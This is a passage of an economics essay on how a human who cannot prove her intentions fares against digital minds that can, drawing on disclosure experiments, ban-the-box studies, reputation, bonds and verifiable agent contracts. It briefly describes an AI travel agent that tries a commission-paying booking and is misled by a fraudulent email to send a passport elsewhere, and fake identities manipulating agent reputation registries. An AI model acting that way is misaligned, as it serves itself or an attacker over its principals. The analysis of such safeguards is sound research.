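Farina and Leccese tested this idea by giving some senders two numbers from 1 to 5 instead of one. These senders could disclose both, either or neither. In theory, a sender who shows only one number must be hiding a 1. Senders behaved as though receivers would see this, and the disclosure rate for 1s and 2s rose from 16.5% to 33.4%. But receivers became no more sceptical. Their guesses about undisclosed numbers stayed close to 3 whether senders had one number or two, so they hardly penalised silence.

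That helps an engineer who proves only her skill, at least if the investor resembles these receivers. If he instead reasons as the theory assumes and wrongly believes that she could also have proved her intentions, proving her skill could make her silence about them look worse.

Her rivals may also benefit from naive receivers. Suppose a good digital mind passes a test 90% of the time and a bad one passes 10% of the time. If each takes the test once and shows the result, a pass is nine times as likely to come from the good mind. If each takes it 50 times and shows only its best result, the bad mind has a 99.5% chance of having at least one pass to show. The investor then learns almost nothing from a pass, even though it is genuine.

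Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied how well people allow for such selection. A sender saw the true state and some noisy signals about it, and could show the receiver up to one or up to three of them, depending on the treatment. The sender had either exactly that many signals, 10 or 50, and the receiver knew how many. Receivers were more sceptical when senders had more signals to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their errors were about equally large for hidden evidence and for selected evidence, but selection did more damage overall because senders with many signals hardly ever needed to hide anything.

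This partly cancels the engineer's benefit from a trusting investor. An investor who overrates her silence may overrate a rival's three best test results by just as much. If places are limited, her rank determines whether she gets one, and a digital mind with 50 tests to choose from can exploit the investor's naivety while she has no results to select.

Farina and colleagues found a minority of senders whom they call "deception averse". These senders showed their best signals when the true state was high but consistently withheld high signals when it was low, although showing them would have misled the receiver in their favour. Such honesty might still hurt the engineer. If a digital mind with poor intentions stays silent on principle rather than show its few flattering results, its silence really is evidence against it, and the investor will have more reason to think badly of everyone who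 is silent.

### Whether AI receivers would be harsher

The investor may be an AI system, or may use one to sort the applications. Such a system might avoid the students' mistake because it could easily work through the unraveling argument, but it could do so without knowing how senders behave.

In Jin and colleagues' fixed-role treatment, the true average after silence was 1.73. The students guessed 2.24 on average, which was too kind. A receiver who had read the theory and always guessed 1 would have been too harsh, and by a larger margin. An AI receiver that assumed every sender would follow the theory could make the same mistake.

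The error would lose the receiver few points. Given how those senders behaved, a receiver who always guessed 1 would have earned about 92 points after each silence, against 95 for the best guess, 1.5. A receiver who ignored the silence and guessed 3 would have earned only about 75. A developer who was unsure how senders would behave would therefore have good reason to make an automatic receiver for this game too suspicious. If the silent group included many unable senders, excessive suspicion would lose more points, but the developer might not notice if the system rejected those senders.

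Language models might instead be lenient towards silence, since they learn from human writing and could pick up human leniency from it. The direct test would be to have current models play the receiver in Jin and colleagues' game, vary the share of senders who have no evidence, and compare the models' guesses with the true averages.

In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues gave language models pairs of descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the model-written description, and did so more than human judges. That preference could hurt an engineer who writes her own letter. But the experiment can't show whether an AI investor would apply a larger penalty to silence, because every item had a description and the models never had to infer anything from missing evidence.

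### People without a credit file

Borrowers without a credit history lack evidence, somewhat like the engineer. A careful person who has never borrowed may have no record showing that they are careful.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated in *Data Point: Credit Invisibles* (2015) that 26 million American adults, or 11%, had no file at the national credit bureaus in 2010. In 2025 it corrected this figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. Its estimate for 2020 was about 7 million, or 2.7%.

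If borrowers could hide their credit files, the fall in the share of people without one from 5.8% to 2.7% would hurt those who still have none. Assuming trustworthiness is spread evenly, the predicted penalty for each of them would rise from 0.31 to 0.36. But a borrower with a bad record usually can't pass as someone with no record, because the lender orders the file directly from the bureau. The lender can therefore see who has no file to show and, like an investor who recognises which applicants are human, will value them at their group's average.

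The Bureau counted people without files but did not measure how much worse lenders treat them than their conduct deserves. Comparing loan terms could easily mislead, because people without files are more likely to be young or to live in poorer neighbourhoods. They might repay less often on average for reasons unrelated to the missing record.

Suppose lenders know that the members of a group without files are worth 0.3 on average, while borrowers with files are worth 0.5. The lenders value the first group at 0.3, its true average, so the group suffers no penalty for lacking files. An observer who compares the two groups may still attribute the 0.2 gap to missing evidence, when it reflects a difference in quality that already existed. This is the most common way to misread such a case. Researchers can avoid it by comparing how lenders rate these people with how they later behave, or by finding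 similar people who differ only in whether they have a file.

This case resembles the engineer's only if the investor can see that she is human. Even then, the cases differ because many people can build a credit file by borrowing a little and repaying it, while the engineer has no similar way to prove her intentions.

### When the law adds a proof or takes one away

Drug tests show what can happen when members of a group that employers distrust get a way to prove them wrong. In *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (2015), Wozniak studied American states that adopted laws on workplace drug testing at different times. Where states passed laws that favoured testing, Black employment in the industries that commonly test rose by 7–30% and relative wages by 1.4–13%. Low-skilled Black men gained most. Wozniak argues that employers had overestimated drug use among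 Black applicants, and that tests let those who didn't use drugs prove it.

An example with invented numbers shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants from some group don't use drugs, but an employer believes only 70 don't, and he wants to be at least 80% sure that anyone he hires doesn't. Without a test he refuses all 100, but with a reliable one he can hire the 90 who don't use drugs.

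The harm in Wozniak's case came from employers' mistaken beliefs about a group, rather than from what they inferred from a refusal to provide evidence. The result suggests that humans would gain from a reliable brain scan if investors underrated them as a group, which adds to the earlier case for cheap scans where the bar is high. But it gives no reason to expect humans to gain while only digital minds can provide the proof. Black applicants gained because they could take the test themselves. If only their competitors had been able to take it, applicants without a test result would have faced the same suspicion as before and stronger rivals.

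Bartik and Nelson, in *Deleting a Signal*, examined the reverse change. Several American states banned employers from using credit reports to screen applicants, partly to help Black jobseekers, who have lower credit scores on average. The bans instead reduced the rate at which Black jobseekers found work by 3 percentage points, and Black new hires became 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. Bartik and Nelson argue that removing a signal most harms the group for which the remaining signals are least informative. Without credit reports, employers had to rely more on other signals, such as interviews, which were less informative about Black applicants than about white ones.

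These jobseekers lost evidence they had been able to use. The engineer never had a proof, so a ban on proofs would take nothing from her directly. It would harm good digital minds that could no longer show their worth, especially if the investor found it hard to judge them in other ways. If the investor can't tell humans from digital minds, a ban would raise his estimate of the engineer from 0.33 to 0.5 in the example of 120 applicants. If he already knows she is human and values her at the human average, his estimate would stay the same, although fewer rivals could prove themselves better.

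"Ban the box" laws provide the clearest evidence of what receivers do when they lose information about individuals. These laws stop employers from asking about convictions on the application form. Agan and Starr, in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. They gave the applicants names that suggested they were Black or white, and assigned criminal records at random. Among employers who asked about convictions before the laws, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%.

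The applicants with Black and white names were otherwise alike, so differences in quality cannot explain the result. Before the law, many Black applicants could show on the form that they had no record. When the law removed that evidence, employers appear to have guessed from names whether applicants had a record.

Studies of actual workers have to compare places, which leaves more room for doubt. Doleac and Hansen, in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), compared areas that adopted the laws at different times and found that employment among young Black men without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how that study had coded the laws and still found a similar effect in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but no clear effect in a larger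 one. The evidence that employers changed how they responded to names is therefore stronger than the evidence that the laws reduced Black men's employment overall.

Being human could play the same part in the venture as a name did in Agan and Starr's applications. An investor who couldn't ask for proofs might rely more on his beliefs about humans and digital minds in general, whether or not they're right. The comparison is limited because names in the experiment carried no information about the applicants, who differed only as the researchers chose. Humans and digital minds might really differ in how often they keep a bargain, but nobody has measured that.

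An experiment like Agan and Starr's could measure the engineer's penalty directly. Researchers would send an investor the same applications from humans twice, first among rivals who mostly cannot prove their intentions, then among rivals who mostly can. The humans would be equally trustworthy both times, so only the change in what their rivals could prove would explain a lower rating the second time.

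## Building trust without proof

The engineer could reassure the investor without proving her intentions or waiting for investors to judge silence more accurately. He wants a partner who won't sell the designs, so she could show him that selling would leave her worse off, or that she will have no opportunity to sell.

### A future worth keeping

Suppose the partners exchange new designs every few months, and in each round each partner can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. In a single round, a partner scores more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

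Repetition can change the answer. Suppose each partner responds to one betrayal by never cooperating again, and counts the next round's payoff at a fraction w of this round's. The fraction is lower for impatient people and for relationships that may soon end. Keeping faith forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − w). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + w ÷ (1 − w). Keeping faith is at least as good when:

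3 ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w ÷ (1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5

The investor can rely on this without knowing the engineer's intentions, because even a selfish partner would cooperate. But it works only if he finds out when she cheats and she cares enough about the future. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) likewise says that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. If he discovered only half of her betrayals, w would have to be at least 0.67. Reputation also gives less protection as the stakes rise. If a betrayal brought her 21 instead of 5, w would have to be at least 0.9, even if he discovered every betrayal.

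It also fails when everyone knows which round is the last. Nothing deters cheating in that round, so neither partner has a reason not to cheat in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the engineer deals with an investor only once, her reputation is at risk only if other investors will hear what she did.

A good record is also evidence about her x. Suppose half of all humans never cheat and the other half cheat in one venture out of five. After ten clean ventures, the investor can be about 90% sure she belongs to the first half. But ten two-year ventures would take her twenty years, and her conduct in small ventures may be weak evidence of what she would do in a large one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists "oscillation", building a reputation and then exploiting it, among the attacks a reputation system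 must withstand. The sign of this failure is a long clean record that ends when the stakes rise sharply.

### Newcomers and people who vouch for them

Newcomers have no record to lose, and cheats can pose as newcomers by taking a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* calls this whitewashing. Where new names are easy to get, people have to distrust newcomers and make them earn trust, which harms the honest ones too.

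In the game above, if w is 0.6 and a cheat can return under a new name, newcomers must get only 1 in each of their first three rounds. Otherwise, cheating and starting again would earn more than cooperating. An honest newcomer faces the same dues and loses 3.9 of the 7.5 she would otherwise have earned, counting later rounds at the same discount.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of AI agent markets, starts from the same problem, noting that reputation disciplines agents less when they can easily replace their identities. The engineer has an advantage over digital minds because she can't easily shed her face or her legal name. An investor who checks her identity has less reason to make her accept worse terms as a newcomer.

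She could also ask someone the investor already trusts to vouch for her. This works if that person knows her well and would lose something by being wrong. It doesn't help people without connections, and it fails when cheats vouch for each other or one cheat vouches for himself under many different names.

Markets for AI agents already have this problem. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries that has run on Ethereum since January 2026, lets agents record feedback on one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents, and that fake identities were manipulating reputations on all three blockchains it examined. *AgentValve* (2026) reported a median fee of 5.5 cents per feedback record on Ethereum and less than half a cent on another chain.

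One defence is to count only the trust that reaches the investor through people he knows, and to cap it. *AgentValve* describes networks in which each member decides how much to risk on another. Suppose two honest members trust a cheat with 5 and 10. Even if the cheat invents a thousand identities to praise it, the cheat and those identities together can't draw more than 15 from the honest members.

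*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on 66 million payments by AI agents. It rated each provider by the chains of payments that linked it to a buyer's trusted network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings took 20% of what those buyers spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method based on similar buyers' choices. The payments averaged only about nine cents, so the test gives little evidence about ventures like the engineer's. If no chain connected her to the investor, she would have no rating.

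The investor can also limit what he puts at risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, advise organisations to treat unknown agents as untrusted and to decide in advance how much to stake on them. The investor could give the engineer one minor design at a time, so an early betrayal would gain her little.

### Bonds and insurance

A bond gives the engineer something to lose in a one-off deal, where betrayal would otherwise bring no later loss. She deposits money with a third party, who withholds it if they catch her betraying the venture. Suppose betrayal would gain her 10 and the third party would catch her with probability 0.8. A bond of 12.5 gives her an expected loss of 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, which cancels the gain. With a larger bond, she does better by keeping the bargain.

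*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes bonds for AI agents that take on high-consequence tasks. An agent would forfeit its bond to the harmed party or to an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

The required bond depends heavily on how accurately the overseer detects betrayal. If the overseer caught only 10% of betrayals, the bond would have to be 100. If it caught 80% but also wrongly blamed 5% of honest partners, the bond would have to be 13.3, and an honest engineer would lose 0.67 on average. A bond can also be too small because of something neither side foresaw. If a competitor offered 15 for the designs, the engineer could expect to gain 5 by selling them, even with the risk of losing a bond of 12.5.

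Bonds leave out people with little money. If the engineer has savings of 5, the largest bond she can post removes the gain only from betrayals worth up to 4. If she borrowed 12.5 for two years at 20% simple interest a year, she would pay 5 in interest. That is more than the 4 the place is worth to her, so she would turn it down however trustworthy she was. Once most honest humans post bonds, a missing bond could count against her much as a missing proof did, because the investor may be unable to tell someone who can't afford a bond from someone who expects to forfeit it.

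Insurance could help by compensating the investor for a betrayal. If a betrayal would lose him 40 and humans betray 10% of ventures, a fair premium is 4. A venture he would have refused can then go ahead for the price of the premium, which helps the engineer most when the investor would otherwise reject every silent applicant. An insurer that covers thousands of ventures can also learn how often humans betray their partners, which one investor may never find out.

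But the insurer can't read her intentions either. If it can't tell humans from digital minds that are withholding proof, and silent applicants as a group betray 15% of ventures, it will charge 6 instead of 4. She then pays for her silence through a higher premium. If the insurer covers only applicants with proofs, she can't get cover and is in the same position as before.

Insurance also doesn't deter betrayal unless the insurer can recover its money from the person responsible. It may weaken deterrence, since an insured investor has less reason to watch his partners. If the chance of catching a betrayal fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the bond would have to rise from 12.5 to 20 to remain a deterrent.

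### Spending money to be believed

The engineer might also try to win trust by giving something up in public, even if the sacrifice verifies nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues show that this can let observers tell every kind of sender apart, but senders who cannot provide proof lose a great deal.

Suppose the investor values an applicant without proof at 0.5 if it has publicly spent at least 0.5, and at zero otherwise. A digital mind that can prove its x will now do so, whether it is worth 0.2 or 0.8, because posing as unable would mean spending 0.5 to receive 0.5. Only the unable applicants spend the money, so the investor correctly values them at their average of 0.5, but they keep nothing because they spent 0.5 to be believed.

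In the earlier example of 120 applicants, the unable ones were worth 15 units and kept 10 after a penalty of 5. With this spending there is no penalty, but they lose those 10 units.

In that version, unable senders don't know their own x, but the general result also covers senders like the engineer, who do. Each unable sender spends exactly her x, and the investor infers x from the amount. Someone worth 0.8 spends 0.8, the investor values her correctly, and she is left with nothing. The arrangement is fragile because a sender worth 0.3 who spent 0.8 would also be left with nothing, so she gains nothing by being honest.

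Because Bertomeu and colleagues favour the equilibrium in which silence is valued most, they reject full separation whenever an outcome with some silence is possible. The full-separation result is therefore better read as a warning than as a forecast. An investor who demands sacrifices from people without proof can learn everything he wants to know but leave them no reason to join.

A sacrifice, like the effort behind an apology, helps an honest engineer only if it would be harder on a dishonest one. Suppose she agrees not to work for any competitor for five years, which loses her 1 unit if she is honest but 12 if she planned to sell the designs and join the buyer. If a place in the venture is worth 8 units, only an honest applicant will sign. The promise has to be enforceable, and it excludes people who can't afford to give up other work. A sacrifice no longer helps when it is just as easy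 for dishonest people, as with letters that AI makes equally easy for everyone to write.

### Acting through an agent that others can check

The engineer could instead let an AI agent handle the designs, and let the investor check the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the word "mandate" for the authority that a person, the principal, gives such an agent. The mandate records what the agent may do, and the principal can revoke it.

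Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model what happens when people can choose such agents. Their "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cheat. People meet in random pairs, see which AI the other has chosen, and play the prisoner's dilemma once.

Some of these people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who like to cooperate when the other person does too. In the paper's numerical example, the payoffs are those used above and mutual cooperation is worth an extra 3 to a conditional cooperator, so she will cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other person will. As in the engineer's case, nobody can see anyone else's preferences.

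Without the moral AI, nobody cooperates unless at least half of the population are conditional cooperators. When it is available, some cooperation occurs once they make up more than a sixth. If they make up a third, 60% of them choose the moral AI, while the rest keep an unconstrained AI and cooperate only with people who are visibly bound by the moral one. Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because they would have to give up cheating. Choosing it therefore commits a user not to cheat and shows that she isn't selfish.

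It also exposes her to exploitation, because selfish people can see that she is bound. In this example, users of the moral AI earn 1 on average, no more than if everyone cheated. Conditional cooperators who keep an unconstrained AI earn 1.4, and selfish people earn 1.8. Ao and Wu assume that preferences which earn more become more common, so conditional cooperators shrink towards a sixth of the population and use of the moral AI falls towards zero.

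The decline stops sooner if people sometimes fail to notice which AI the other is using. If they notice half the time, it stops when conditional cooperators are a third of the population. The decline goes further if users have a small chance of bypassing the moral AI's constraint, because they are still trusted but can occasionally cheat, which keeps the moral AI attractive for longer.

These results assume that people must deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, then in one equilibrium everyone uses the moral AI, turns away anyone who doesn't, and earns 3. Other equilibria still favour selfish people. Partners in a venture can refuse, so the engineer should bind herself only if the others do too. The long-run prediction is less certain, since people's real preferences may not spread according to how much they earn from them.

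Ao and Wu assume that an AI can be bound. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) sets out a way to do it. The agent works inside an "Airlock", open software that both parties check by attestation before they sign. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract, whatever happens while it runs. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

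In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only the consulate to receive the passport, and requires hotels rated at least 7. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so the agent can't produce a valid proof and the booking fails. A fraudulent email then persuades the agent to send the passport elsewhere, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent has booked the trip and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that it has finished, and the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets that money back.

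Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The descriptions of the agent's tools cover everything those tools could do.
- The Airlock starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it there between the agent's actions.
- The Airlock runs as specified.
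- Its records match what happens in the world.
- The written terms capture the protection that the parties want.
- The agent can act only through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions concerns what the agent wants, so an opaque digital mind that can't prove its intentions could work under such a contract as safely as a readable one. This may be the most promising alternative to proof for opaque minds. But Ciliberto and colleagues don't measure whether people can write suitable contracts, or whether agents can find the proofs at a reasonable cost. They note that access for people and smaller organisations will depend on those costs and on the terms that Airlock providers set.

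### What the engineer can still do herself

A contract of this kind binds the agent but not the engineer, who is outside the Airlock. She could revoke the agent's mandate and appoint another agent, copy the designs from her screen, or describe them to a competitor from memory. If the designs then reached a competitor, the investor would lose even though the agent's log showed no breach and the proof was correct.

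Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that isolating an agent doesn't stop misuse by other parties, so the Airlock has to control whatever they could misuse. In the travel example, it holds the passport, and even the agent never sees the contents. The venture could have an Airlock hold the designs for two years and end the engineer's share if she withdrew her agent. If she never saw the designs, she would have nothing to sell, so the investor wouldn't need to know her intentions.

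That works only if she can contribute without seeing the designs. If her job is to improve them, she has to look at them, and she can't prove afterwards that she has forgotten them. Schlegel and Sun point out that an AI agent can prove it has forgotten if it runs in secure hardware that deletes what it learned, although researchers have shown attacks on such hardware. The engineer could leave all the design work to such an agent, but the investor might then use the agent without her.

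Delegation can still reduce how much trust she needs. Suppose she needs to see only a few of the designs, so that her gain from betrayal falls from 10 to 2. With a 0.8 chance of being caught, the bond falls from 12.5 to 2.5, which she can afford with savings of 5.

The engineer may also need someone else's permission to use an agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) considers online platforms that can block a user's AI agent, which weakens the user's bargaining position after she has invested in the agent. It suggests protecting users' right to use agents that meet verifiable requirements for risk reduction and accountability. This would help the engineer if she could find an agent that qualified, but not if she couldn't afford certification.

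The best of these methods for her depends on how often she will deal with the investor and how much she would gain from a betrayal.

| Means | One-off dealings | Repeated dealings | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Works only if future partners will hear of a betrayal | Works if she is patient and betrayals come to light | A good fit, and a way for newcomers to build a record | Weak, because one betrayal can be worth more than the future |
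| Vouching | Works if the person vouching knows her and has something to lose | Most useful before she has her own record | A small, capped amount of trust is enough | Few people will risk enough on her |
| Bond | Works if a third party can detect betrayal | Works, but ties up her money | Affordable for most people | Strong if large enough, but excludes the poor |
| Insurance | Compensates the investor but may not deter her | Premiums can fall as the insurer learns | May not be worth arranging | Useful unless the insurer demands proof |
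| Costly signal | Works if it is harder on cheats than on honest people | Matters less once she has a record | Rarely worth the sacrifice | The cheat's loss must grow with the stakes |
| Verifiable agent | Works without any shared history | Partners can reuse the same contract | Practical if standard contracts are cheap | Strong only if she can't misuse the designs herself |

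## Choosing rules that limit the penalty

Even with bonds, good records and supervised agents, some trustworthy humans will be excluded. A government could tell investors how to treat silence. The government would have less reason to do this if investors were likely to be lenient anyway, for example by announcing in advance that they will value every silent applicant at 0.5.

### Why leniency rarely pays the receiver

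In *Evidence Games* (2015, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017), Hart, Kremer and Perry compared a receiver who decides how to respond after seeing a sender's evidence with one who commits beforehand to a response for every message, including silence. They proved that, under certain conditions, both receivers treat senders exactly the same way.

In one example, a dean wants to pay each professor as close as possible to what the professor is worth. Half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the silent professors are worth 50 on average, and the dean pays each of them 50.

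Publishing a pay scale in advance wouldn't help him. To get professors to show bad evidence, he would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them more than the others would make his errors larger. His best scale pays both groups 50, which is what he would pay without publishing one.

The same holds in the venture. Suppose the investor wants to minimise the average squared gap between what he pays applicants and what they are worth. If he promises s for silence and pays everyone else their proven x, that average is:

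q[1/12 + (0.5 − s)²] + (1 − q)s³/3

The part multiplied by q covers the unable senders, and the rest covers the able senders below s, who withhold. The total is smallest when q(0.5 − s) = (1 − q)s²/2, the same equation that gave the silence value t. At q = 0.25, his best promise is therefore one third, with an average squared error of 0.037. A promise of 0.5 would raise the error to 0.052.

If the receiver slightly raises s, the value he assigns to silent senders, the only senders who switch to silence are worth almost exactly s, and he values them correctly whether they disclose or not. He can therefore improve only the balance of his errors among senders who were already silent, and correct reasoning balances those errors without a promise.

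Hart and colleagues rely on four main assumptions:

- Every sender wants the highest reward it can get, whatever its x.
- Senders can show all or part of their evidence but cannot fake any. If one sender can pass for another, it can also pass for anyone the other could pass for.
- Full disclosure has a slight edge. Senders choose it when they would do equally well either way, and there is a tiny chance that any sender reveals everything.
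- Whatever the receiver believes about a sender, one reward is best for him, and he does worse the further he moves from it.

A promise can help when senders want different things. In another of their examples, a professor with no evidence is worth 60 and one with bad evidence is worth 30, but the second wants a salary close to 50 because higher pay brings unwelcome duties. Without a promise, both stay silent and get 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 70 for silence, both salaries are equally far from 50, so the second professor is willing to show the evidence. The dean then overpays the silent professor by 10 and pays the other correctly, instead of being off by 15 for each. An investor could be in this position if some digital minds disliked having too much responsibility.

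*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart 2025) gives a more general test. If the sender has a finite number of strategies, a promise gains the receiver nothing as long as small changes to the best promise never make the receiver's payoff jump. The dean's promise fails this test because if he paid 69 for silence instead of 70, the professor with bad evidence would hide it, and the dean would overpay that professor by 39.

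Some senders may also dislike hiding things. Osun and Ozbay consider commitment together with aversion to lying in *Evidence Games*. Suppose that withholding a proof feels to a digital mind like losing 0.1. A mind worth 0.2 would still withhold its proof when silence pays 0.33. If the investor promised 0.24 for a proof of 0.2, the mind would show it, and he would overpay by 0.04 instead of 0.13. He would have to promise in advance, because after seeing the proof he would rather pay 0.2. The engineer would gain too, because the minds that stayed silent would be worth more on average.

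The theorem also assumes a fixed set of applicants, but a harsh investor may drive good humans away. In the earlier example, the six humans worth more than 0.8 withdrew. Suppose a promise of 0.4 would bring them back. Because more digital minds would withhold, he would then pay silent applicants a total of 4.2 units more than they are worth, even counting the six. To come out ahead, he would need each of the six to bring him at least another 0.7 on top of their x, or about 1.2 beyond what he pays them. That is a lot to require, though it could happen where skilled people are scarce.

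Silent senders might try to negotiate better treatment together. Gieczewski and Titova (October 2026) ask whether any group of senders could announce a joint change of behaviour that would benefit all its members and that no other sender would be both able and willing to join. They show that the equilibria Hart and colleagues select survive this test. If no two groups of senders have the same pooled value, no other outcome does. The result depends on betweenness, the condition that a merged group's value lies between the values of its parts.

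In the venture, the engineer and the other unable applicants could announce that their silence is innocent and ask for 0.5. But the 30 digital minds hiding low scores would also gain from making that announcement, and nothing stops them, so the investor would have no reason to believe it. Under these assumptions, better treatment for the engineer has to come from new evidence or from a rule that somebody imposes on the investor.

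### Forbidding adverse inference

Under the most direct rule, investors could not hold silence against anyone. With 120 applicants, 30 of them unable, the investor would have to value every silent applicant at 0.5. This would remove the unable applicants' total loss of 5 units, which averages 0.042 per applicant across all 120.

It also gives the 45 digital minds worth less than 0.5 a reason to withhold their proofs. As in the earlier calculation, the 75 silent applicants are then worth 0.35 on average, so the investor overpays each by 0.15. His total loss is 11.25 units, or 0.094 per sender. Only 5 of those units go to the unable, and the rest go to the digital minds that withhold their proofs.

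| Share unable, q | Gain to the unable, per sender | Receiver's loss, per sender | Share of his loss that reaches the unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.094 | 44% |
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.120 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.124 | 3% |

The rule is therefore most wasteful when few people lack proof, which is also when each of them suffers most from the penalty.

An investor who expects to lose 0.094 on each applicant may stop investing. To break even, he could instead pay everyone 0.094 less than the value he assigns them. The engineer would then get 0.41, still better than 0.33. But if another investor, perhaps in a country without the rule, pays proven applicants their full x, those worth more than 0.5 will go there. The 75 who remain are worth 0.35 on average, so he has to lower his offer to that. Digital minds worth between 0.35 and 0.5 then do better elsewhere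 too, and this continues until silence is worth one third again. The rule can't raise the engineer's value for long unless it covers almost every investor she could deal with, or someone covers the investors' losses.

He might also formally obey the rule but look for other clues. Nobody can observe what he concludes from silence, and he can blame a refusal on the applicant's manner or on experience with similar applicants. After bans on asking about criminal records, employers appear to have used applicants' names to guess who had one. If he decides that humans as a group are a poor risk, the rule will have led him to penalize applicants for being human instead of for staying silent.

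At the most selective level, the rule doesn't help even if the investor follows it faithfully, because he requires 0.7 and turns away an applicant he values at 0.5.

### What the right to silence protects

American criminal courts already have such a rule, which forbids jurors to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. Hart and colleagues think their theorem counts against the rule, because a court that wants accurate verdicts gains nothing by promising to ignore silence. They point to England, where a 1994 law lets courts hold it against defendants if they rely at trial on something they didn't mention when questioned.

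Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein argued in 2000 that the right to silence can help innocent people, including those who never use it. If silence looks bad, a guilty suspect has reason to invent a story, and invented stories that the police can't check make the true accounts of innocent suspects less believable. If silence is safe, the guilty suspect may prefer it, because a lie could be exposed.

Suppose 50 innocent suspects give true alibis that nobody can check, and 50 guilty suspects give false ones. A jury should give each alibi a 50% chance of being true. If a right to silence persuades half of the guilty suspects to say nothing, 50 of the remaining 75 alibis are true. If it persuades all of them, every remaining alibi is true.

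Stephanos Bibas replied in 2003 that the right helps only the guilty. Real suspects seldom calculate this way, and most talk to the police whether or not they are guilty. But silence might protect an innocent suspect more directly. If she tells the truth and a mistaken witness contradicts her, she could look like a liar.

The two sides disagree partly because they assume different things about lying. In the model of Hart and colleagues, senders can hide evidence but can't invent it, whereas Seidmann and Stein's suspects can invent a story. The engineer's letter is like an alibi that nobody can check, so Seidmann and Stein's argument could apply to her if dishonest digital minds pose as humans and write similar letters. A rule that protected open refusal might lead the dishonest minds to refuse instead, which would make her letter more believable. That works only if lying carries a real risk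 of exposure, because otherwise they would have no reason to stop writing false letters.

### Forbidding the use of proofs

A different rule would stop investors from using proofs at all, so that nobody's silence would stand out. Such a rule may be needed because consent does little to limit the use of proofs. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that control over personal information doesn't protect people when others gain by sharing theirs. One insurer already offered discounts of up to 25% to drivers who let it monitor them, and he asks how long it would be before refusing amounted to admitting bad driving.

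He also describes a company that was installing iris scanners across León, Mexico. Convicted criminals had to register, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer because, as one of its executives explained, opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

Peppet compares three ways for the law to respond. A "don't ask" rule stops receivers from requesting information. It usually fails because people with good news volunteer it, and receivers then draw conclusions about everyone else. A "don't tell" rule stops senders from volunteering it. American law stops banks from volunteering their examination results, since customers might flee any bank that didn't announce a good one. But a general ban on truthful statements about oneself would conflict with free speech, and people can often convey the same information another way.

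Colleges that promise to ignore applicants' finances can still favour wealthier students by admitting more of those who apply early for a binding place. Students who need aid are less likely to apply this way, because it would stop them from comparing aid offers. An investor who couldn't look at proofs might similarly favour minds that had chosen a readable architecture.

Peppet thinks "don't use" rules are the most likely to work. They forbid receivers to act on information, however they got it, as the American law on genetic tests does for health insurers. They are also hard to pass, because they prevent a use of information that both parties want. He expects opposition from the people with the most favorable information to disclose, who are often powerful and well educated.

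Under a perfectly enforced ban, the investor in the venture would value every applicant at 0.5 and break even, because 0.5 is the true average. The unable would gain 5 units, and the able minds below 0.5 would gain 6.25. These 11.25 units would come from the 45 digital minds worth more than 0.5, which would lose 0.25 each on average. The investor loses the same total when he must ignore silence, so the ban moves the loss from him to trustworthy minds.

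It can also prevent worthwhile partnerships. With a bar of 0.7, the investor would accept nobody, although 27 digital minds could have proved they were good enough.

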